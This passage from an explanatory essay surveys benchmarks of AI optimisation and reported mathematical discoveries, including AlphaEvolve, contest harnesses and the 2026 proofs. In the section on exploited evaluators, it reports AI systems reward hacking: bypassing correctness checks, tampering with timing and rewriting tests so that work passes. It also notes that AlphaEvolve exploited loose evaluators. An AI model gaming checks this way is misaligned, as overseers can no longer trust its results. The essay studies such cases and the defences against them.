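AlgoTune, which Ori Press and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on 154 numerical tasks, such as factorising a matrix or compressing data. For each task, a model receives a working program, usually built on a standard library, and has to write a faster one that still gives correct answers. The accompanying agent can edit, run and time its code until it has spent a dollar on model calls.

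The best programs were on average 1.72 times as fast as the originals. But Press and colleagues found that the models mostly made surface-level changes, such as calling a faster library function or compiling slow Python code, and did not discover new algorithms. Such changes are a sensible first step, especially on a budget of one dollar. This finding may no longer describe the models of late 2026, but it shows that you can't tell from a speedup alone how much thought went into it.

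The average can mislead too. Suppose a system makes one program 10 times as fast and fails to improve two others, so its speedups are 10, 1 and 1.

arithmetic mean = (10 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4

harmonic mean = 3 ÷ (1/10 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.43

If each program originally took 10 seconds, the total time fell from 30 seconds to 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 seconds, a speedup of 30 ÷ 21 = 1.43. The harmonic mean therefore gives the speedup of the whole job, provided the programs originally took equally long. The arithmetic mean gives the impression that the system typically makes programs four times as fast, although none of the three sped up by that amount.

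The harmonic mean is also better for measuring breadth. Even an infinite speedup on the first program would raise the mean only to 1.5, the same as a speedup of 1.5 on all three. AlgoTune uses the harmonic mean partly for this reason, and counts a failed attempt as a speedup of 1.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Starting in early 2024, Anthropic asked applicants for performance-engineering jobs to speed up a program running on a simulated chip. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes its history in Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants within the time limit, so Hume changed the test to start where the model had got stuck. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best applicants within the new two-hour limit.

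People given unlimited time could still beat the models on the test. But an employer can't give applicants unlimited time, and a two-hour score no longer distinguished a strong engineer from someone who had handed the job to Claude. Hume replaced the test with a set of puzzles that used a tiny, peculiar set of instructions. The puzzles looked less like the job, but Opus 4.5 did poorly on them because they also looked less like anything in the training data, which made the test useful again.

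### OPT-BENCH and AI4AI-Bench

In *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from feedback or just benefit from more attempts. They ran each of 19 models twice, once with a record of its earlier attempts and results and once without. Twenty tasks were machine-learning problems from the contest site Kaggle, and the other ten were classic NP-hard problems, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

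After 20 steps, GPT-4o did better with the record on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks, which would almost never happen by chance. On the NP-hard tasks, it did better with the record on only four of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can tell from a falling accuracy score which way to go, but not from a message such as "invalid cycle". The models also had to write out each answer directly rather than write a program to search for it, so these results are weak evidence about contests like AtCoder's. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and some gained little from the record even in machine learning. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, did better with it on 11 tasks and worse on nine, about what would be expected by chance.

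*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests optimisation in which a system can't quickly find out whether an idea worked. It gave coding agents ten research projects, each with its own method for training or modifying an AI model. An agent had four hours on one powerful chip to improve each method, guided by an approximate measure that took little compute. The agent's code then ran from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent could never access scored the resulting model.

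A score of 0 means a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the project's original method, and 1 is a perfect result. Above the original method,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the remaining distance to perfection that the agent closed)

The average score over 290 attempts in August 2026 was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 0.250, and 124 attempts made the project worse. The scores are low partly because the scale is harsh. On one task, a score of 1 would require a language model to predict every word with certainty, which no model could do. Chi and colleagues also provide no human scores for comparison, and stronger models have come out since.

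What the agents changed is more informative. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the model's way of learning and adjusted things like settings and running time, averaging 0.126. The other 122 changed the learning itself and averaged 0.226. Stronger models may have been more willing to try this, so the choice may not explain the whole difference. But when Chi and colleagues raised the agents' reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. AlgoTune's finding about surface-level changes therefore seems to apply to some agents of 2026 too, at least at low reasoning effort.

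### Exploited evaluators

A system that optimises a score may find ways to raise it without doing the task. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced large speedups from a system that wrote code for graphics chips. It then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. Some of these attempts interfered with the timing instead of making the program faster.

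Anthropic published its old hiring test as an open challenge and found that none of the most impressive entries from the first day was valid. In each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier, and the people who submitted the entries may not have known.

Cheating was much rarer in METR's other tasks. METR suggests the model may have cheated more in the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function. Hiding the evaluator, as Chi and colleagues did, removes that opportunity. Liang and colleagues also kept their final scorer outside the agent's workspace and restored the agent's instructions, including a ban on weakening any check, before every session. Such precautions matter more in open-ended optimisation than in Go, because nobody knows how good a score can get and an impossible result can be mistaken for a breakthrough.

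### How long headroom lasts

Imajuku and colleagues argue that ALE-Bench will remain useful after AI systems surpass the best people, because the true optimum is out of reach and scores can keep rising. AHC039 supports this so far, since the raw score still measures differences between the entries that beat the human winner.

The benchmark's "performance" value is less durable because it depends on rank among human contestants. A program that narrowly beats the winner and one that wins by a wide margin both rank first. Testers who want to compare superhuman systems will have to use the raw scores, which are hard to interpret. A 4% lead on AHC039 might reflect a major new idea or a few hours of polishing. The number of extra days people would need is a better unit, but Psyho's estimate of it was a guess.

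Contests with a maximum score stop measuring improvement sooner than those without one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, where the best human scored 498.27. That leaves less than 65 points to measure further improvement. OpenAI's system got the maximum score in AtCoder's exact-answer division.

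Measuring speed as well as the number of problems solved can leave more room for improvement, because a program can keep getting faster after it has solved every problem. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, November 2026) describes a program that Claude agents wrote over 14 days to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. With ten minutes per level, the program solved only ten more of the 3,272 levels in a standard collection than its best rival, but it was about 3.2 times as fast on levels that other programs could solve.

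So headroom does keep these tests informative about the task itself. As with Go, it adds nothing about a system's ability at other tasks.

### Variety compared with Go

AtCoder's problems cover routing, planning, multi-agent control, puzzles and statistical inference. Contestants have to read a new problem description in ordinary language, work out what would make a good solution, and write a program that finds one. AlphaGo could do none of these things, and winning such a contest even by a small margin requires more kinds of work than winning at Go.

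The problems are less varied than their subjects suggest, because a few techniques solve many of them. Imajuku and colleagues found that models did best where simulated annealing works well, and ALE-Agent's instructions included advice on that technique. Iwata observed that before AHC058 the agent had tended to use solutions the problem's author expected and to gain places through good implementation. A system that could only write and tune annealing programs might do well in short contests.

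Liang and colleagues' study is a better check on breadth, because the same model in the same harness attempted six kinds of task. With the bold instructions, the model beat the human winner on AHC039. Its best programs also matched or beat many records for packing circles into a square, and exceeded published results at recognising when two listings describe the same product. It was only average at a variant of Tetris, landed in the middle of the published results for finding formulas that fit data, and fell short of the best trained networks at the number puzzle 2048. These comparisons are rough, since the published systems often worked under different limits. Still, the six tasks cover a much wider range than AlphaZero's three board games.

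OpenAI's two wins in July 2026 also suggest some transfer, since exact-answer problems reward proof-like reasoning more than trial and error. If the same model competed in both divisions, its skill was not limited to annealing. Both are still programming contests, though, and neither shows how well the model would do on a task without an automatic score.

### Model, harness and compute

A contest score depends on the model, the harness and the budget. The clearest evidence comes from ALE-Bench, where Imajuku and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten problems in several harnesses.

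| Harness around Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness | 903 | $3.25 |
| ALE-Agent, basic version | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| ALE-Agent with advice on standard techniques | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| ALE-Agent with the advice and a wide search over many programs | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The same model went from the bottom fifth of human contestants to the top 7%. Most of the gain came with the wide search, which produced about 1,000 programs per problem. Repeated sampling works so well in these contests because the system can score its own attempts. If a single attempt had a 1% chance of producing a winning program, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and the system could identify it by its score. Without a reliable score, it would be hard to find a winning program among the 100.

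A similar effect appears in the exact-answer problems of the IOI. One of Ginsburg's smaller models scored 291 on the 2025 problems, well below the gold-medal threshold. With a harness that let it generate, test and correct many solutions, it scored 468, comfortably above the threshold. On Anthropic's hiring test, where fewer clock cycles are better, Claude Opus 4.5's solution took 1,790 cycles after a casual session, 1,487 after 11.5 hours in a harness, and 1,363 in an improved harness.

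More computing doesn't always help much. On AHC039, 16 rounds of refinement cost 26 times as much as a single attempt by Claude Opus 5 and improved the score by only 1.2%. The single-attempt score is the median of 15 tries (Sakana AI, *ALE-Bench Leaderboard*, 2026), so it was not a lucky one. A few sentences of advice made a much larger difference. All ten of Liang and colleagues' runs with the bold instructions beat all ten with the cautious ones, by 12% on average. The cautious instructions told the model to stop once it had a working solution, so it isn't surprising that they lowered the score, but an outsider looking at the low score could easily have blamed the model.

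A harness can greatly improve a capable model's results, but it seems to do little for a model that can't use feedback. When Liang and colleagues put two cheaper Claude models in the same harness with the same instructions, both scored significantly lower, and the weakest, Haiku, barely improved from session to session. In OPT-BENCH, the smallest models did worse with a record of their earlier attempts than without one.

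The remaining contribution is human preparation, which can be hard to see on the day of the contest. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams have eight hours to make a slow web service handle more traffic. According to *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026), the winning entry in 2026 ran Claude Code for the full eight hours without human intervention. Its owner, a former chief technology officer, had spent more than three months on the harness, testing it on past problems and on new ones he wrote himself. Another team also left the coding to AI and prepared a template and tools in advance. It came 36th, according to *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* (pirosiki, 2026). The tools assumed the wrong database, and the AI repaired them during the contest.

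## Reported discoveries of new algorithms and mathematics

Attempts at discovery usually become public only when they succeed, whereas contest organisers publish a full ranking on a fixed set of problems, including the failures. A reported discovery is therefore like a medical case report of one patient who recovered after an unusual treatment. It may be striking, but readers can't tell from it how often the method fails or whether the result would have been found anyway.

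Discoveries have one advantage over contests, which is that nobody can have given a system the answer to a problem that no person has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a guide to a benchmark of open problems, treats the results up to July 2026 as an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* lists what earlier results left unclear, including whether the problems mattered and how hard people had tried to solve them.

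### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) was a specialist system that searched for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. It treated the search as a game, which it played much as AlphaZero plays chess, using a neural network designed for the purpose. It found many new methods. But according to Davis's *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because nobody there managed to extend it to other problems.

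FunSearch (2023) instead represented each candidate solution as a short Python function, had a language model rewrite it, and kept the versions that scored well. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why searching among programs can work better than searching directly among the objects they produce. Short programs can often describe elegant mathematical objects, but not many of the messy candidates on which a direct search gets stuck.

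AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced, extended this approach to whole files of code.

| | AlphaTensor | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new candidates | purpose-built neural network | small language model trained on code | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
| What it changes | multiplication methods | one function of 10 to 20 lines | files of up to hundreds of lines |
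| Language-model samples | none | millions | thousands |
| Does a stronger language model help? | not applicable | no | yes |
| First reported uses | matrix multiplication | four mathematical problems | matrix multiplication, over 50 mathematical problems, four engineering problems |

AlphaEvolve works in a loop.

1. A person writes the evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts of the program that may change. The starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The person can also add advice, equations or research papers.
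2. The system takes one program from its archive as a parent, and a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many quick ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. It can start with easy tests, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
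5. The system stores the program and its score in the archive, and the loop starts again. Selection favours high scores but preserves some variety, because a program that looks mediocre now may lead to a better one later.

Novikov and colleagues say that people define "what" and AlphaEvolve figures out "how". AlphaEvolve's loop needs an automatic evaluator, so they exclude tasks that require experiments by hand.

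### Strassen's 49 multiplications and AlphaEvolve's 48

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns the multiplication of 4×4 matrices. The 2×2 case comes first. If the first matrix has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has the rows (e, f) and (g, h), the four entries of their product are

ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg, cf + dh

That takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

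M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)

M₂ = (c + d)e

M₃ = a(f − h)

M₄ = d(g − e)

M₅ = (a + b)h

M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)

M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top-right entry is M₃ + M₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh) = af + bh. The top-left entry is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, the bottom-left is M₂ + M₄, and the bottom-right is M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. The method needs more additions, but for large matrices the saved multiplications matter more.

The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's method treats each matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks and multiplies the blocks in seven steps. Each step is itself a 2×2 matrix multiplication that takes seven multiplications, so the total is 49. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which may involve the square root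 of −1.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that adjusts the numbers in a candidate method until the method gives the right products. The evaluator scored each version of the program by how few multiplications its methods needed and how often it reached that number from different random starts. After 15 rounds of changes, the program was much better and found the method. The same approach set records for 14 matrix sizes.

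Google DeepMind (2025) presented the result as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, the best previously known "in this setting". The qualification matters, because critics pointed to older methods with fewer than 49 multiplications. One follows from an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

This replaces two multiplications with three, but a program can compute x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ once each and reuse them, because x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices this way takes 48 multiplications: two for each of the 16 entries in the result (32), two for each of the four rows (8) and two for each of the four columns (8).

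Winograd's identity holds only if x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so it can't be applied recursively to blocks of a matrix. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the older methods and this limitation in a footnote. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, which was new. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 1,074 million multiplications with the ordinary method, 282 million with Strassen's method at every level, and 255 million with AlphaEvolve's.

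Davis doubts that the saving has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the method could need up to 144 of these for two real 4×4 matrices. Other researchers have since removed this objection with a 48-multiplication method that uses only rational numbers. Davis also notes that much faster methods exist in theory but are useless in practice.

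Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next target as a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices using 47 multiplications. It warns that more computing power might be enough to find one, without any mathematical insight. The same could be true of the reduction from 49 multiplications to 48.

### Fifty problems and Google's data centres

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems where the goal is to find the best object of some kind, such as the densest packing of shapes. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them, though many of those results probably cannot be improved, and beat it on about 20%.

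One record was for the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, where the previous best was 592. The proven upper limit is 868, so nobody knows how close 593 is to the maximum.

The 20% figure is closer to a proper success rate than most reports of discoveries give. But as Davis objected, DeepMind had at first published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. It did not report how many settings its researchers tried, how much time they spent or how much computing power they used. Setting 13 records with one run per problem would be much more impressive than setting them after months of adjustment.

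The results from Google's data centres are easier to assess, because Google could compare them with the methods they replaced. In one case AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are mostly idle. With c as the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take and m as the share of its free memory, AlphaEvolve's rule is

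score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, that machine scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory on another, that machine scores about −10.1. The rule therefore keeps jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave the remainder of the other unusable.

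Google tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then deployed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the software that trains Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

These are valuable improvements on expert work, in systems that Google already had every reason to optimise. AlphaEvolve also has a broader range than AlphaTensor, since the same system handled geometry, job scheduling and chip code. Davis still calls its range "remarkably narrow", and objects to a headline in *Nature* that described it as general-purpose. A person had to supply a new evaluator for each new task, so AlphaEvolve is general only across problems for which someone has already defined a score.

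### What people supplied to the 67-problem study

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, answered part of Davis's complaint by testing AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reporting its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of it in others. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most.

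Some of that preparation had a large effect. One problem asks how many equally thick cylinders can all touch one another. The search was faster and produced better results when the evaluator used a score based on the distances between the cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs. A small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives the search no guidance, while the distance-based score rises as the cylinders move closer.

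Like the systems that cheated on coding tests, AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in its evaluators. For example, one evaluator was supposed to confirm that a function was positive everywhere but checked it only at certain points. People had to write stricter evaluators.

The clearest measurement of human help comes from work on Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to find the smallest such set. For a grid of q by q points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out a number of points roughly proportional to q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, without saying how to construct one. Its results immediately became much better, and it eventually found sets that left out about that many.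 When q is 10,201, q^(3/2) is about eleven times as large as q log q.

The hint was only that better solutions existed, with no method for finding them. Nobody can confidently give that hint for an open problem, so rediscovering a known result with such a hint is an easier test than finding a new result without one.

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. After AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets in three dimensions from complicated surfaces, the researchers simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction.

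Preparation can take far longer than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would guide it towards valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues' shorter figure may reflect practice, since they report getting better at prompting the system over time.

"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" concludes that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. According to the paper, it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

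### Simple baselines and missing parts

Researchers have to remove part of the search or compare it with a simpler method to measure what it contributed. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Results on both tasks got clearly worse when the language model always saw the starting program instead of programs from the archive. They also got worse without background information in the prompt. Using only a small language model worsened the results on matrix multiplication.

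An independent comparison was less favourable to the search. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first samples many programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second does this in batches, and gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. For comparison, they ran ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with models from the same family and the same budget of $20 a problem.

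| Problem | AlphaEvolve (reported) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sampling in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

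Sampling in batches matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's reported results on four. Even plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. But none of the low-budget runs came close to AlphaEvolve's best-known geometric record, 593 spheres, so these results don't show that simple sampling could have produced it. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of a better search method.

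Changing the problem (Novikov's "what") had a larger effect than changing the search (the "how"). On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every other method stopped at the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem themselves so that a program could search a larger class of functions more easily. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

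Other researchers dispute how good the baselines are. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that they do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any field, and reports that they do worse in the three fields it tested. But its own method is also simpler than the evolutionary systems and is competitive with them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open evolutionary system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Together, these findings make it unlikely that success depends on one particular search procedure.

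A stronger language model seems to matter more on harder problems. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per output token. On an easy inequality, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for less money, a few dollars in total. On Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. More attempts can make up for a weaker model on easy problems, so a record on such a problem is poor evidence that the model is capable.

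A tester who wants to credit the model with a discovery should publish the results that the same model gets with plain repeated sampling and that a weaker model gets in the same harness. Neither comparison would show how much credit belongs to the person who formulated the problem.

### Proofs without a numerical score

The mathematical results of 2026 need a different explanation, because many of them came from general models that had no score to optimise. OpenAI resolved the "unit distance" conjecture, an 80-year-old question in geometry, with what Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes as "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Later, an internal version of its general model Astra solved ten open problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, and people then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts,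 according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Other results took far more computing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. According to Peoples Gazette's *90-year-old maths problem solved in 88 hours* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent if they all ran throughout. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

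AlphaEvolve improves a program a little at a time because its evaluator can distinguish slightly better programs from slightly worse ones. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, gives much less guidance. It can confirm that an intermediate result is correct, but it doesn't measure whether that result brings the system closer to proving the theorem.

Making many attempts doesn't remove this difficulty. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts would still almost certainly all fail. To succeed with that many attempts, the model has to choose ideas well enough to raise the odds of each one, or the agents have to build on one another's work.

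The harness can still matter. In *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026), a workflow that revised its intermediate goals solved three long-standing problems, including a 1970 conjecture related to magnetically confined plasma. Without it, the same underlying system failed on two of the three. The runs also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough control, but few other reports of new proofs include any control.

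### A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming

The result most directly relevant to algorithm optimisation is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026. Linear programming finds the best choice of quantities when the goal and all the limits are linear. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to bake for the highest profit, given its flour and oven time. Airlines and factories solve very large linear programs.

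Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that linear programming had lacked a strongly polynomial algorithm, one with a limit on its arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had long solved linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, but the number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data.

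Sorting 100 prices takes the same number of comparisons whether the prices have three digits or thirty, but finding a secret number by repeatedly halving the range takes more guesses for every extra digit. Before November 2026, nobody knew whether linear programming could be like sorting in this respect. The mathematician Stephen Smale had included the question in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

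An evaluator like AlphaEvolve's could not have guided this discovery. It could time a candidate algorithm on a million examples, but the guarantee has to cover every possible input. A strongly polynomial algorithm might even be slower than existing software on all the examples. The model had to produce an argument for the guarantee along with the algorithm, which made the task harder to pass by trial and error than speeding up a program.

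In February, Natura (2026) had narrowed the problem by proving, in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, that a short path to the best solution always exists if each step may cut through the interior of the space of possible solutions. He pointed out that an algorithm that could find such short paths would settle Smale's question. If OpenAI's model followed that suggestion, he deserves some of the credit for the strategy.

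On the same day, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A linear program's possible solutions form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, moves along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the shortest route between two corners never needs more edges than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the distance between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit only slightly, and researchers then asked whether some polynomial limit always holds. OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial limit always holds.

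AlphaEvolve could not have found this counterexample by building shapes and measuring them. Huiberts cites an AI's estimate that the smallest shape in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. No computer could store such a shape, so the model had to reason about it without constructing it. Huiberts sees little practical use in the result, because real simplex software doesn't follow the simple walk the conjecture describes.

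Kalai had organised open online collaborations that tried to solve the Hirsch problem in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture, a question about patterns in families of sets, in 2015 (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). OpenAI's papers of 24 November resolved both problems and gave a fast algorithm for finding the best strategy in a class of games that involve chance.

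But the credit is harder to divide between model and researchers than in the AlphaEvolve studies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much computing the Hirsch proof took, what instructions the model received or how much its researchers steered the work. Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but this doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

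### Counting successes and failures

Djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved in total from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

This count addresses one objection to case reports. The ranking depends on what mathematicians had written, so the AI companies could not inflate the count by announcing solutions to obscure problems. In half a year, 32 leading problems were solved, which is too many to be explained by a few lucky picks.

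It is not a success rate, though, because it pools many systems and teams, includes work done partly by people, and doesn't record how often systems failed. Separate figures suggest that failures are common. A comment in Understanding AI on an article about the ten Astra results gives a guess that OpenAI's model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. According to the same comment, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's fixed list, mostly less interesting ones. Another agent attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine.

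Low success rates like these are weak evidence against the systems' ability, since most mathematicians also fail at most famous problems. The rates matter because companies choose which successes to publicise. A reader who hears only about the solved problems will expect a model to solve the next one, although it will probably fail.

Errors were another risk before formal checking became routine. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Within a day it had retracted three and revised another 14 (Grossman 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). Those 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but nobody could have read most of them in a day.

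### General capability, or strength where answers can be checked?

These results can be read as strong evidence of general capability. They come from number theory, geometry, fluid dynamics and the theory of algorithms, and OpenAI credits the Astra results to a general model. AlphaEvolve needed a new evaluator for every problem, but a model that can resolve a conjecture after an ordinary question does not. The results also go beyond counterexamples, which some suspect are AI's main strength. Djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

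The more cautious reading is that all these tasks have answers that somebody can check. Developers can train a model on vast numbers of mathematical problems and reward it for correct solutions. They can then run thousands of attempts on an open problem and discard the wrong ones. Mathematical problems are also stated precisely, and nearly everything relevant to them is written down. A model could become superhuman under these conditions and remain unreliable at work that lacks them, and AI systems are still weaker at tasks that require judgement.

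Both readings accept that the models are general across mathematics, a far wider field than Go or protein folding. They differ over how much this predicts about the models' ability in other fields. Some transfer is likely, because skills such as dropping a bad approach, combining distant ideas and keeping a long argument consistent are useful in nearly every kind of research. But the proofs can't show how well those skills work when no checker catches the mistakes. For now, the autumn's results are much better evidence of general capability than AlphaEvolve's records, though still incomplete.

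A more demanding test would be whether a model can pose an important new question. People posed the unit distance, Hirsch and sunflower problems and decided that they were important. If a model proposed its own conjecture and mathematicians later built a field around it, the model would have succeeded without people giving it a target. This test has the same drawback as Hassabis's idea of inventing a game as deep as Go, since it might take decades to find out whether the question was good.

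## Tests made of unfamiliar tasks

Developers can prepare their models for mathematics even when the test problem is an open conjecture. Testers can prevent much of that preparation by inventing tasks and keeping them secret. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI, which began as the puzzle collection that Chollet published in 2019 with his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two more versions.

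### How a grid puzzle works

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

In an invented example, the first input has three blue shapes on a black background, and only the tallest remains in the output, now red. That shape also has the most cells. In the second pair, the tallest shape is a thin line, and it disappears. A squat block with more cells stays and turns red. So the rule must be to keep the shape with the most cells and paint it red. The test input has five shapes, and the solver has to draw the output.

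According to the launch report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people need about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, where a rule may have several steps or treat some shapes as symbols.

ARC Prize hides the puzzles it uses for official scores so that systems can't memorise the answers. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples, so a system can't learn the rule from thousands of cases. The puzzles also require little prior knowledge, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* limits them to abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early without much teaching, such as seeing a group of cells as an object. A test in written English would favour systems trained on more text.

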